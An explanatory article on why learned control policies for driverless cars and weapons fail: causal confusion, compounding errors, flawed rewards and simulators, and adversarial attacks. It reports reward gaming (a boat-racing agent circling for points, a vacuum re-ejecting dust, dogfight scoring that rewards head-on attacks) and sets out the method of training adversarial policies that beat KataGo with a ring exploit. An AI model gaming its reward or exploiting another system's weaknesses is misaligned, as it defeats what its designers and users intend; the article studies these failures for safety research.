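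Even careful demonstrators can't show what to do in a situation they never meet. If it appears only a few times, training may largely ignore it. Suppose a police officer is waving traffic through a red light in one of every 10,000 recorded decisions. A network that gets all of these wrong and everything else right agrees with the drivers 99.99 per cent of the time. Training reduces the average error, and correcting the network's response to police officers would barely lower it. An engineer who checks only the average will see an excellent score. As *AutoAgent0* (2026) puts it, rare interactions are underrepresented in training "but can dominate closed-loop safety". Closed-loop means that the car's own actions affect what happens next, as they do on a real road.

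Military designers have a harder version of this problem. A car company can record ordinary driving every day, but armed forces rarely see combat, and in exercises their own soldiers have to play the enemy. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that a machine performs as intended only if the data it collects in use match the data its developers worked with. War makes a match unlikely because conditions are harsh and change quickly, and because the enemy can change them on purpose. For example, if an enemy discovers that a drone ignores vehicles with red crosses, it can paint red crosses on its lorries. Recordings that were accurate when the developers made them would then be misleading.

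Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two errors in recognising objects. In one experiment, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. In a video demonstration in October 2020, a military sensor company showed a targeting program that it said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the program marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A machine that has copied a good tactic will still use it at the wrong time if it makes such errors.

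Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR (2021) released the report. "Inevitable" is fair, at least for machines that stay in use for long, but "unforeseeable" is too strong as a general description. John Hawley warned about Patriot's brittle engagement rules years before the battery in Kuwait shot down the Tornado, and staff officers can be assigned to imagine how an enemy might attempt deception. They will miss some possibilities, and a system that fails in an unexpected way may give its crew no sign of a problem until after it has fired.

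### Learning the wrong cue

A network can match the demonstrators' actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and an identical network trains on the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light is on almost every time the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking very accurately from the light alone. On the road, it fails to brake for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out, because the light comes on only if the car is already braking. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to use the view through the windscreen.

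The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues created the same problem in simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave some networks the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number in a corner of the screen. Demonstrators often repeat an action for several moments, so the previous action predicts the next one well. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without the extra input or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves in unseen recordings better than the other networks did, but played worse.

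De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the realistic city of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks had the same design, but only one received the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
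| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted people better drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. The exact collision ratio is unreliable because collisions varied a lot between tests, but this network did worse on all three measures of driving. A high score on recordings is therefore not enough reason to approve a cloned policy. Mandlekar and colleagues found the same with robot arms. The version of a network that best predicted unseen demonstrations succeeded between 10 and 100 per cent less often than the best version.

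Information about the past can also help, as memory did for the robots that Mandlekar and colleagues trained, which improved a great deal. They suggest that a person's next movement depends partly on what the person has just done, which a network without memory can't take into account. Yet when they gave a network with memory extra readings of the arm's joints and speed, its success rate fell by roughly half or more. Whether an input helps seems to depend on the task, and engineers have to find out by running the machine.

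Researchers have named the most common variants. In the inertia problem, a network learns from recordings of traffic queues that a stationary car usually stays stationary, so once the car stops, it may never pull away. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the copycat problem, in which a network infers the previous action from past observations and repeats it. More recordings may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) analyses a robot whose input already contained part of the correct output, so the network could imitate that part perfectly by copying it. Because the data fully support this shortcut, it is one that "no amount of data removes".

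De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. With twenty possible cues, there are 2^20, or about a million, subsets the network could use. They train a single network to work with any subset, then find the best one either by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and scoring the results. In their tests, this needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert. But they had planted the misleading cues themselves, in fairly simple settings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that researchers have so far needed a separate fix for nearly every variant of the problem, and that none of these fixes has been shown to work on another variant. Some researchers doubt that confusion about causes is the right explanation, and instead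 blame the feedback between a machine's actions and what it observes next.

### How small errors compound

That feedback causes trouble even if the network has learned the right cues. If a cloned car drifts ten centimetres too close to the kerb, the network has few examples of how to steer back, because the recorded drivers stayed in the middle of the lane. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong and take the car further from anything in the recordings, so the car's own actions cause distribution shift.

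Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the average rate at which the policy errs in situations that the expert's own driving produces, and let T be the number of decisions in the task. If each wrong decision costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute (T = 600). With an error rate of 0.001, its policy would make 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 errors on average if errors didn't compound. If they do compound, the upper bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 errors, so more than half of the decisions could be wrong.

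A policy reaches the bound of 360 only if its errors come at the worst time. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of getting the first decision wrong and makes no other errors on the expert's path. Its average error rate over the 600 decisions is still 0.001. If a wrong first decision makes every later decision in the minute wrong too, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.6 × 600 = 360. If instead the policy has a 0.001 chance of error at each decision until its first mistake, and every decision after that is wrong, the expected number is about 149. A policy that can always get back on course within a few decisions does far better than either. The bound therefore shows how bad the result can be despite a low error rate, but it is a poor prediction of what a particular car will do.

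Doubling the length of the task doubles the total error if mistakes don't compound, but quadruples the upper bound on that error if they do. A network that looks reliable in ten-second tests could therefore be much less reliable over an hour.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert drives first, and engineers train a policy on the recordings as usual. Then the policy drives, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The engineers add these answers to the earlier recordings, train a new policy on the combined data and repeat the process. After several rounds, they keep the policy that performs best.

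If the car drifts towards the kerb in the first round, the second policy trains on the expert's advice about how to steer away from the kerb. The error rate that matters is now the rate in situations the learner itself reaches, so a mistake no longer takes it somewhere its training did not cover. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

uTε,

plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate that the best policy can achieve over all the situations visited during training. The number u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of no more than 5, then with the same error rate the main term is 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3 instead of 360.

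DAgger avoids the quadratic bound only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. The error rate can also be higher than in plain cloning, because the learner visits stranger situations and its policy must handle them all.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the character trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to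 get past one from right beside it.

In a game, a kart that leaves the track reappears on it, but on a public road somebody must be ready to take over from a policy that engineers expect to make mistakes. The expert must also judge what to do without controlling the car. Simulation avoids the danger if it is realistic enough. The expert's habits still limit the result, because an expert who sees nothing wrong with rolling stops will recommend them in every round.

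### Later revisions to the theory

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the gap between cloning and asking an expert during training comes from how engineers measure errors in training. For more than a decade, researchers had commonly taken the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is fundamentally worse.

Foster and colleagues study log loss, a penalty equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the action the person took. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The penalties over a whole demonstration add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network would have made all of those choices. Training with log loss therefore makes the whole run more likely to match the expert's, and Foster and colleagues use this to limit the chance that the network departs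 from the expert at any point. If that chance is 0.001 over a run of 600 decisions, the network makes at most 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 wrong decisions per run on average, even if every decision after the first departure is wrong.

For a given number of demonstrations, the guaranteed limit then grows in proportion to T instead of T², so a task of 600 decisions needs roughly 600 times fewer demonstrations for the same guarantee. Ross and Bagnell's formula still holds for any given error rate, but Foster and colleagues show that demonstrations can reduce errors faster than the older analysis assumed.

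Their result requires that the expert always take the same action in the same situation, that the network be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and that the same network make every decision. Under these conditions, asking the expert during training can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. Human drivers don't fit the conditions well, because they react differently on different days and may respond to a siren that the car's sensors don't record. When the expert varies, error can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues think that asking an expert probably does help in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

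*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some tasks with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is worse than quadratic. A chess program can choose exactly the move an expert would, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will nearly always be slightly off. If an error of one millimetre grew by 5 per cent per step, it would be about 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

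Imitating an expert can destabilise a machine even when disturbances would die out if left alone. The demonstrations may fit two different accounts of how the machine responds to its controls, and corrections that steady it under one account can destabilise it under the other. A network that imitates the expert closely still runs this risk, because there is no way to tell from the recordings which account is true. In one simulation built to be difficult, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

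The proof covers smooth policies that choose each action from the present situation with little or no randomness. Many current robots use other kinds, such as policies that commit to a short sequence of actions before reacting again, or diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise. Both did better in the researchers' simulations. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a worst case, and the walking robot in Foster's tests showed no such growth in error even though its actions were continuous. An engineer can't tell from the theory alone which result a new vehicle will resemble, so long tests with the policy in control are necessary.

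### Clean and noisy recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain cloning keeps errors under control if the expert can stabilize the machine and the demonstrations cover enough of the situations around the ideal path as well as the path itself. A demonstrator who makes small errors and corrects them can therefore be more useful than one who makes none. The laps driven by Ross's kart drivers were too alike to teach recovery.

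Cleaning the training data can remove this useful variety. *DreamVLA* (2026) describes training a humanoid robot only on runs in which a simulated expert succeeded. This improved the quality of the demonstrations but left fewer from difficult scenes, and smooth successes may contain few corrections. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a robotics competition in which one team discarded unusually short or long recordings. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into a robot's movements.) A flawed recording may contain both a mistake and an excellent recovery, so keeping it teaches the robot both, and deleting it loses the recovery. The suggested solution is to judge each segment separately.

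For a driverless car, this could mean having a program nudge the vehicle off line on a test track and training only on the driver's response, so that the data records a good action from a bad position. "Garbage in, garbage out" is a poor guide to demonstrations because it doesn't distinguish bad situations from bad actions. It usually helps to include strange situations in the data, but not wrong responses to them, although Mandlekar's network with memory could tolerate quite a few clumsy responses.

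### Whether more data solves the rare cases

Cloned driving does improve on average with more training compute. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that failures fell as a power law with training compute when models of increasing size controlled a car in closed-loop tests. The models that better predicted recorded traffic also tended to drive better. The *Grand Theft Auto V* results, which seem to contradict this, came from two networks with different inputs, whereas these tests compared different sizes of one design. Prediction scores may therefore be a reasonable guide for comparing similar models but a bad one for deciding what information to give them.

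Under a power law, the computing needed to reduce failures grows quickly. If, for illustration, failures were proportional to computing raised to the power −0.3, ten times the computing would halve them, but cutting them to a hundredth would take about 4.6 million times as much. Researchers have found similar patterns for the amount of data. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), one group found that driving improved by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Another found that robots improved steadily with demonstrations in more environments and with more kinds of object.

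These trends combine all failures, so rare cases could improve more slowly than the average. *AutoAgent0* cites Fail2Drive, a 2026 test in which driving systems did persistently worse on routes with unusual events than on matching ordinary routes. Choosing the right recordings helps more than collecting everything. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a large 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

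*OpenLongTail* (2026) goes further by adding synthetic recordings of rare events to real ones. In simulation, the version of its driving model that scored best with cyclists and in work zones had no collisions in those scenes or in scenes with uncommon vehicles, but it had a collision in 12.5 per cent of the scenes at complex junctions. That is one in eight, which suggests that there may have been few test scenes. This would make the collision-free results weaker evidence than they look.

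Engineers can collect or generate more examples of driving through work zones because someone has already identified work zones as a situation to cover. A company with thousands of cars will also record some events that nobody anticipated, but it must then find them among millions of hours of uneventful driving and check that the driver responded well.

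## Learning tactics by trial in simulation

Behaviour cloning can teach a machine only manoeuvres that somebody has recorded. Reinforcement learning lets the machine try manoeuvres of its own, usually in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. At each step the machine takes an action, and the simulator computes the new situation and a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. The first actions are more or less random. Over millions of attempts, a training program raises the probability of actions that led to a high total reward.

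The resulting tactics inherit every error in the simulator and the reward. Suppose engineers train a car to deal with slow tractors on country roads. The car loses 0.01 points for each second behind the tractor and 100 points for a collision, so it loses 0.6 points by waiting for a minute. If overtaking at once has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in a collision, the expected loss is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points. The car will therefore overtake, and crash about once in 200 attempts. The engineers would see those crashes in the simulator and could raise the penalty to 100,000. But if the simulated oncoming drivers always brake in time, overtaking never ends in a crash during training. The car then learns to overtake however large the penalty is, because it never incurs one.

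*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives two well-known examples of a wrong reward. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game circled on the spot to collect points instead of finishing the race. In the other, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust ejects the dust to collect it again.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Between November 2019 and August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a range of practice opponents. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level, while the most advanced had trained by fighting older versions of itself.

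On 20 August 2020 the winning program in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's program, which came second, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

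Heron's program favoured head-on gun attacks, in which it flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. The Center for Public Integrity described the contest as three days of "playing chicken" with enemy jets. US fighter pilots may not make such attacks in practice fights because of the danger of collision. The contest's scoring rule, which Pope and colleagues set out, helps to explain why they paid off in the simulator. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

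(3,000 − d) / 2,500.

This formula includes the distance of the attack but not its direction, so a shot from the front scores as much as a shot from behind. Suppose two aircraft fly at each other at 500 mph each. They close at about 1,470 feet a second and cross the scoring zone in 1.7 seconds. An aircraft that keeps its aim throughout does 0.85 units of damage, nearly as much as it would do in one second at the closest scoring distance. Both pilots get the same chance, so the one who aims better does more damage. A third of a second later the aircraft would collide unless one turned away, but the formula does not include that risk.

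Heron's program aimed so well partly because the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the sensor errors that pilots always face in combat. The cone was two degrees wide, which is about 17 feet across at a distance of 500 feet. If the positions had been wrong by 50 feet, the program would have missed most of its shots at that range. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the program's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was still far from real F-16 combat training.

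Banger had a virtual-reality headset whose displays were meant to match the information the programs received. But he had to read them while flying, whereas a program could adjust its controls 50 times a second. During the event he said that he lost much of his "life" in the first turn of a fight (The Next Web, 2020). Five fights against one pilot are also a small sample. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce an excellent player of this particular game, but not that the program had learned good air combat tactics.

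The runner-up had a different problem with the reward, because an untrained program almost never points its nose within a degree of the target and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate achievements that experts consider useful. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour nobody intended. Such rewards also limit how good the program can become, because the developer supplies part of the solution. To train their own practice opponents, DeMay and colleagues preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder, although someone then has to design the tasks.

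### Learned pilots in a real aircraft

DARPA planned to move from the simulator to small drones and then to full-sized aircraft. For the last stage it used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the computer off. Software trained by machine learning first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The software began in defensive positions, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew nose to nose with the other aircraft, coming within 2,000 feet of it. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots did not need to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

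In the real aircraft, the programs had to obey the safety rules that people follow in practice fights, including limits on how close two aircraft may come. DARPA's team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That figure includes all kinds of changes, so it doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was, but the programs clearly changed between the simulator and the aircraft. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while a program flew it in a mock dogfight. The Air Force has also begun converting more F-16s to test such software.

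These flights are much stronger evidence than the contest was that a learned pilot can cope with real air and real controls. But the opponent was friendly, whereas an enemy would study the program. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect finding and exploiting the weaknesses of such systems to become a permanent part of military strategy. Researchers have studied this kind of attack in most detail in the board game Go.

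### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure search in visits per move, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64.

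Unlike the dogfight programs, KataGo trained in a simulator with no errors, because the rules of Go are the whole of its world. Its reward was also right, since it depended on winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless trained opponents that beat it almost every time. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but could not read its internal settings. Their method had four main parts:

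1. The attacker started with a random network and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn.
2. The training program used only the attacker's moves, so the attacker learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. The researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to later versions and more search as the attacker improved.

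The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against this protected version, with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training budget, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around some of its stones, then slowly encircles the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the attacker captures the ring, often only one move before. According to the researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs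 have difficulty evaluating ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo using 4,096 visits, far more search than it needs to beat any human. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but more search didn't solve the problem.

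The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other Go programs. An engineer who judged KataGo by its record against strong players would have had no reason to suspect the weakness.

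### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won with a slightly different ring in 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

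Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after KataGo had practised much more, and also tested two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its judgement from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that the original type caused the trouble with large rings. The table gives the new attackers' results, including two figures for the December 2023 network from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

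| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, no defence made the program as good as human players, who find all these rings easy to deal with. KataGo had practised against many rings without learning whatever general idea lets an amateur recognise the danger in a new one. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

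Since the network type is not the main cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice in positions that its own style avoids. The rules and reward were correct, so if they are right, the gap in the program's knowledge came from the choice of opponents. A car that trains among simulated drivers who all behave much alike could have a similar gap.

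In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to generate attacks with less computing.

Their tests cover networks up to May 2024. Outside contributors have since trained stronger ones, which the KataGo project added to its website in March and April 2026. In ordinary play KataGo is still stronger than any human player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Greater strength alone did not remove the ring weakness before, so it may not have done so now.

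These results matter most for weapons, because few people on the road want to make a driverless car crash. An enemy who captured or bought a copy of a drone's software could practise against it, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. Engineers can run the same kind of attack on their own machine before release.

### Varying the simulator

For machines that work in the physical world, engineers often deal with errors in the simulator by randomising its settings. They give each training run a different value for the grip of the road, chosen from a range, and can do the same with the weight of the vehicle, the delay in its brakes or the colour of the sky. A tactic that works only with one exact value will then score badly on average, so training will favour tactics that work across the range.

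In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation. A program widened the ranges as the hand improved. The real hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although neither had been part of the training. However, it solved fully scrambled cubes in only about a fifth of attempts.

Randomising helps only with things the designers chose to vary, and only within the range they chose. A car travelling at 15 metres a second needs roughly 14 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip, is 0.8. It needs 23 metres at 0.5 and 115 metres at 0.1, which is typical of ice. If the designers vary friction between 0.5 and 0.9, the car may learn to leave a gap of 25 metres, which is enough in every simulated run but far too short on ice. They could extend the range down to 0.1, but unless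 the car can estimate the grip while driving, it might then leave about 115 metres on a dry road too.

Some omissions are harder to fix because the simulation has no parameter for engineers to vary. If the simulated cyclists never wobble, training the car on a thousand different road surfaces won't teach it about cyclists who do. Designers therefore still have to list the relevant factors, this time for training.

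Programs can choose some of the settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which picks combinations of environment and opponent that are hard for the learner, and MADRID, which searches for settings in which a finished program performs badly. Such methods can find dangerous combinations that no designer would have thought of, such as a slight slope with a particular opponent, but only among settings the simulator can represent.

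Randomising also leaves the reward unchanged. Even if DARPA's contest had varied the wind and the aircraft's weight, a head-on shot would still have scored as much as one from behind.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Engineers can't write down exactly what they want, so the reward they give a machine is an approximation, called a proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as unknown to the machine. In this model, given the true reward, the proxy carries no further information about the environment where the machine will work. This reasonably describes designers who have not foreseen that environment.

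Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a machine treat the proxy as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they foresaw, not as a definition of what is good everywhere. They use the term "inverse reward design" for inferring the true reward from the proxy.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer, Alice, wants it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass, and gives it a reward that produces this behaviour on her training map. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. When the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, it will go straight through if it takes the reward literally. But Alice's map had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence of whether she minds lava.

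The method expresses this with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis in the light of evidence. Each possible true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of steps on dirt. The probability of w after the machine has received the proxy is

P(w | proxy, training map) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The terms on the right are:

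- P(w), the probability of those weights before the machine receives the proxy.
- φ, the average amount of each feature that a machine following the proxy would collect on the training map.
- w·φ, the score of that behaviour if w were the true reward.
- β, a number that is higher the more competent the designer is assumed to be.
- Z(w), the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. It corrects for weights that would make any behaviour look good.

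Suppose the robot's training route has five steps on dirt, one on grass and none on lava. With true weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, the route scores 5 × (−1) + 1 × (−3) = −8. A lava weight of −10 adds 0 × (−10) = 0, so the score is −8 whether or not Alice minds lava. No other proxy could have led the robot to lava on that map, so Z(w) doesn't depend on the lava weight either. The robot therefore learns something about dirt and grass from this evidence, but the probability of a lava penalty stays the same.

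Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because the computer would have to work out the best route for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a random sample of proxies or by treating the proxy as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map, with a higher β counting as more demonstrations.

### The lava experiment

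Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps by measuring how often the robot's route touched lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had lava on 5 per cent of their squares.

In the simplest test, one of the robot's sensor readings identified lava, but its proxy reward was designed without lava in mind. In a second test, two sets of sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but not for lava, which looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. A robot that took the proxy reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. With inverse reward design, the robot went to the real target, which both sets identified correctly. In both tests, the method greatly reduced contact with lava.

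The researchers then made the task more realistic by removing the lava reading. Each type of terrain now produced a scattered pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The method worked about as well as in the simple tests when the robot reasoned directly about the 50 numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known types. Because the classifier had no category for lava, it sometimes labelled lava as target, which removed much of the evidence that the square was strange before the robot could use it. Many driverless vehicles also classify objects before choosing a manoeuvre, so this weakness could matter a good deal in practice.

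### The cost of caution

A machine that is uncertain about the reward also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a path through unforeseen terrain takes 4 steps and the path around it takes 7. The terrain's penalty is either 0 or 10, with equal probability.

| Way of choosing | Cost of going through | Cost of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reward literally | 4 | 7 | Through |
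| Use the expected cost | 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 7 | Round |
| Assume the worst | 4 + 10 = 14 | 7 | Round |

A machine that allows for doubt goes round under either rule. If the chance of the penalty falls to 20 per cent, the expected cost of going through is 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so a machine that minimises expected cost takes the short path, while one that assumes the worst still goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot assume the worst among a sample of plausible rewards, because averaging them discards most of the information about how uncertain the robot is. This made it avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk round an unfamiliar pot of gold. Its behaviour also depends on what it compares its options with. In one version, it tends to stay where it is whenever it is very uncertain, which may be the most dangerous choice for a vehicle in traffic.

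Excessive caution could badly slow a machine that often meets new things. A delivery robot might come across an unfamiliar surface 50 times a day, with one in a thousand of these surfaces being harmful. If it takes a three-step detour every time, it walks 3,000 extra steps in 20 days to avoid, on average, one penalty. That is far too many if the penalty is equivalent to 10 extra steps, but easily justified if the robot would otherwise fall down a shaft and injure someone. The designers therefore have to estimate how harmful unforeseen things could be, which is hard.

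Better starting probabilities would help. The original method had no basis for rating lava as more dangerous than wet leaves, but a current vision-language model could usually tell them apart and estimate the danger of each. If the model put the chance of a penalty for wet leaves at 2 per cent, the expected cost of the short path would be 4.2 and the robot would walk through them. This would still depend on the model recognising what was in front of the robot.

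*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) replaces the single proxy reward with a series of questions in which the designer compares possible rewards. A program chooses the questions whose answers should be most informative. In 2021 Zhiyang He and Anca Dragan applied a related idea to a simplified driving task. Their program looked for situations in which the current reward might be wrong and showed them to the designer during development. The car's behaviour in new situations improved faster than when designers found the failures themselves.

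Such questions reduce needless caution, because a designer who sees the pot of gold can say that the robot should pick it up. But the published tests used small or simplified worlds. The original method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the machine can measure, and that a computer can repeatedly calculate the best route. Neither assumption is realistic for a car in city traffic. A program can also generate questions only about scenes it can simulate, so the designer will never get a question about lava if the simulator has none.

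## Testing and estimating what has been missed

A car that learned to overtake among simulated drivers who always brake will pass every test in the same simulator. The most obvious evidence that it is safe enough to release is a long test drive without an accident, but the strength of that evidence depends on how rare accidents are.

### What failure-free miles prove

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives N miles without one is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent:

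(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, an engineer whose car has driven N miles without a fatal crash can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is below 3/N per mile. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without one. The true rate may be far lower, but the engineer can't show that from these miles alone.

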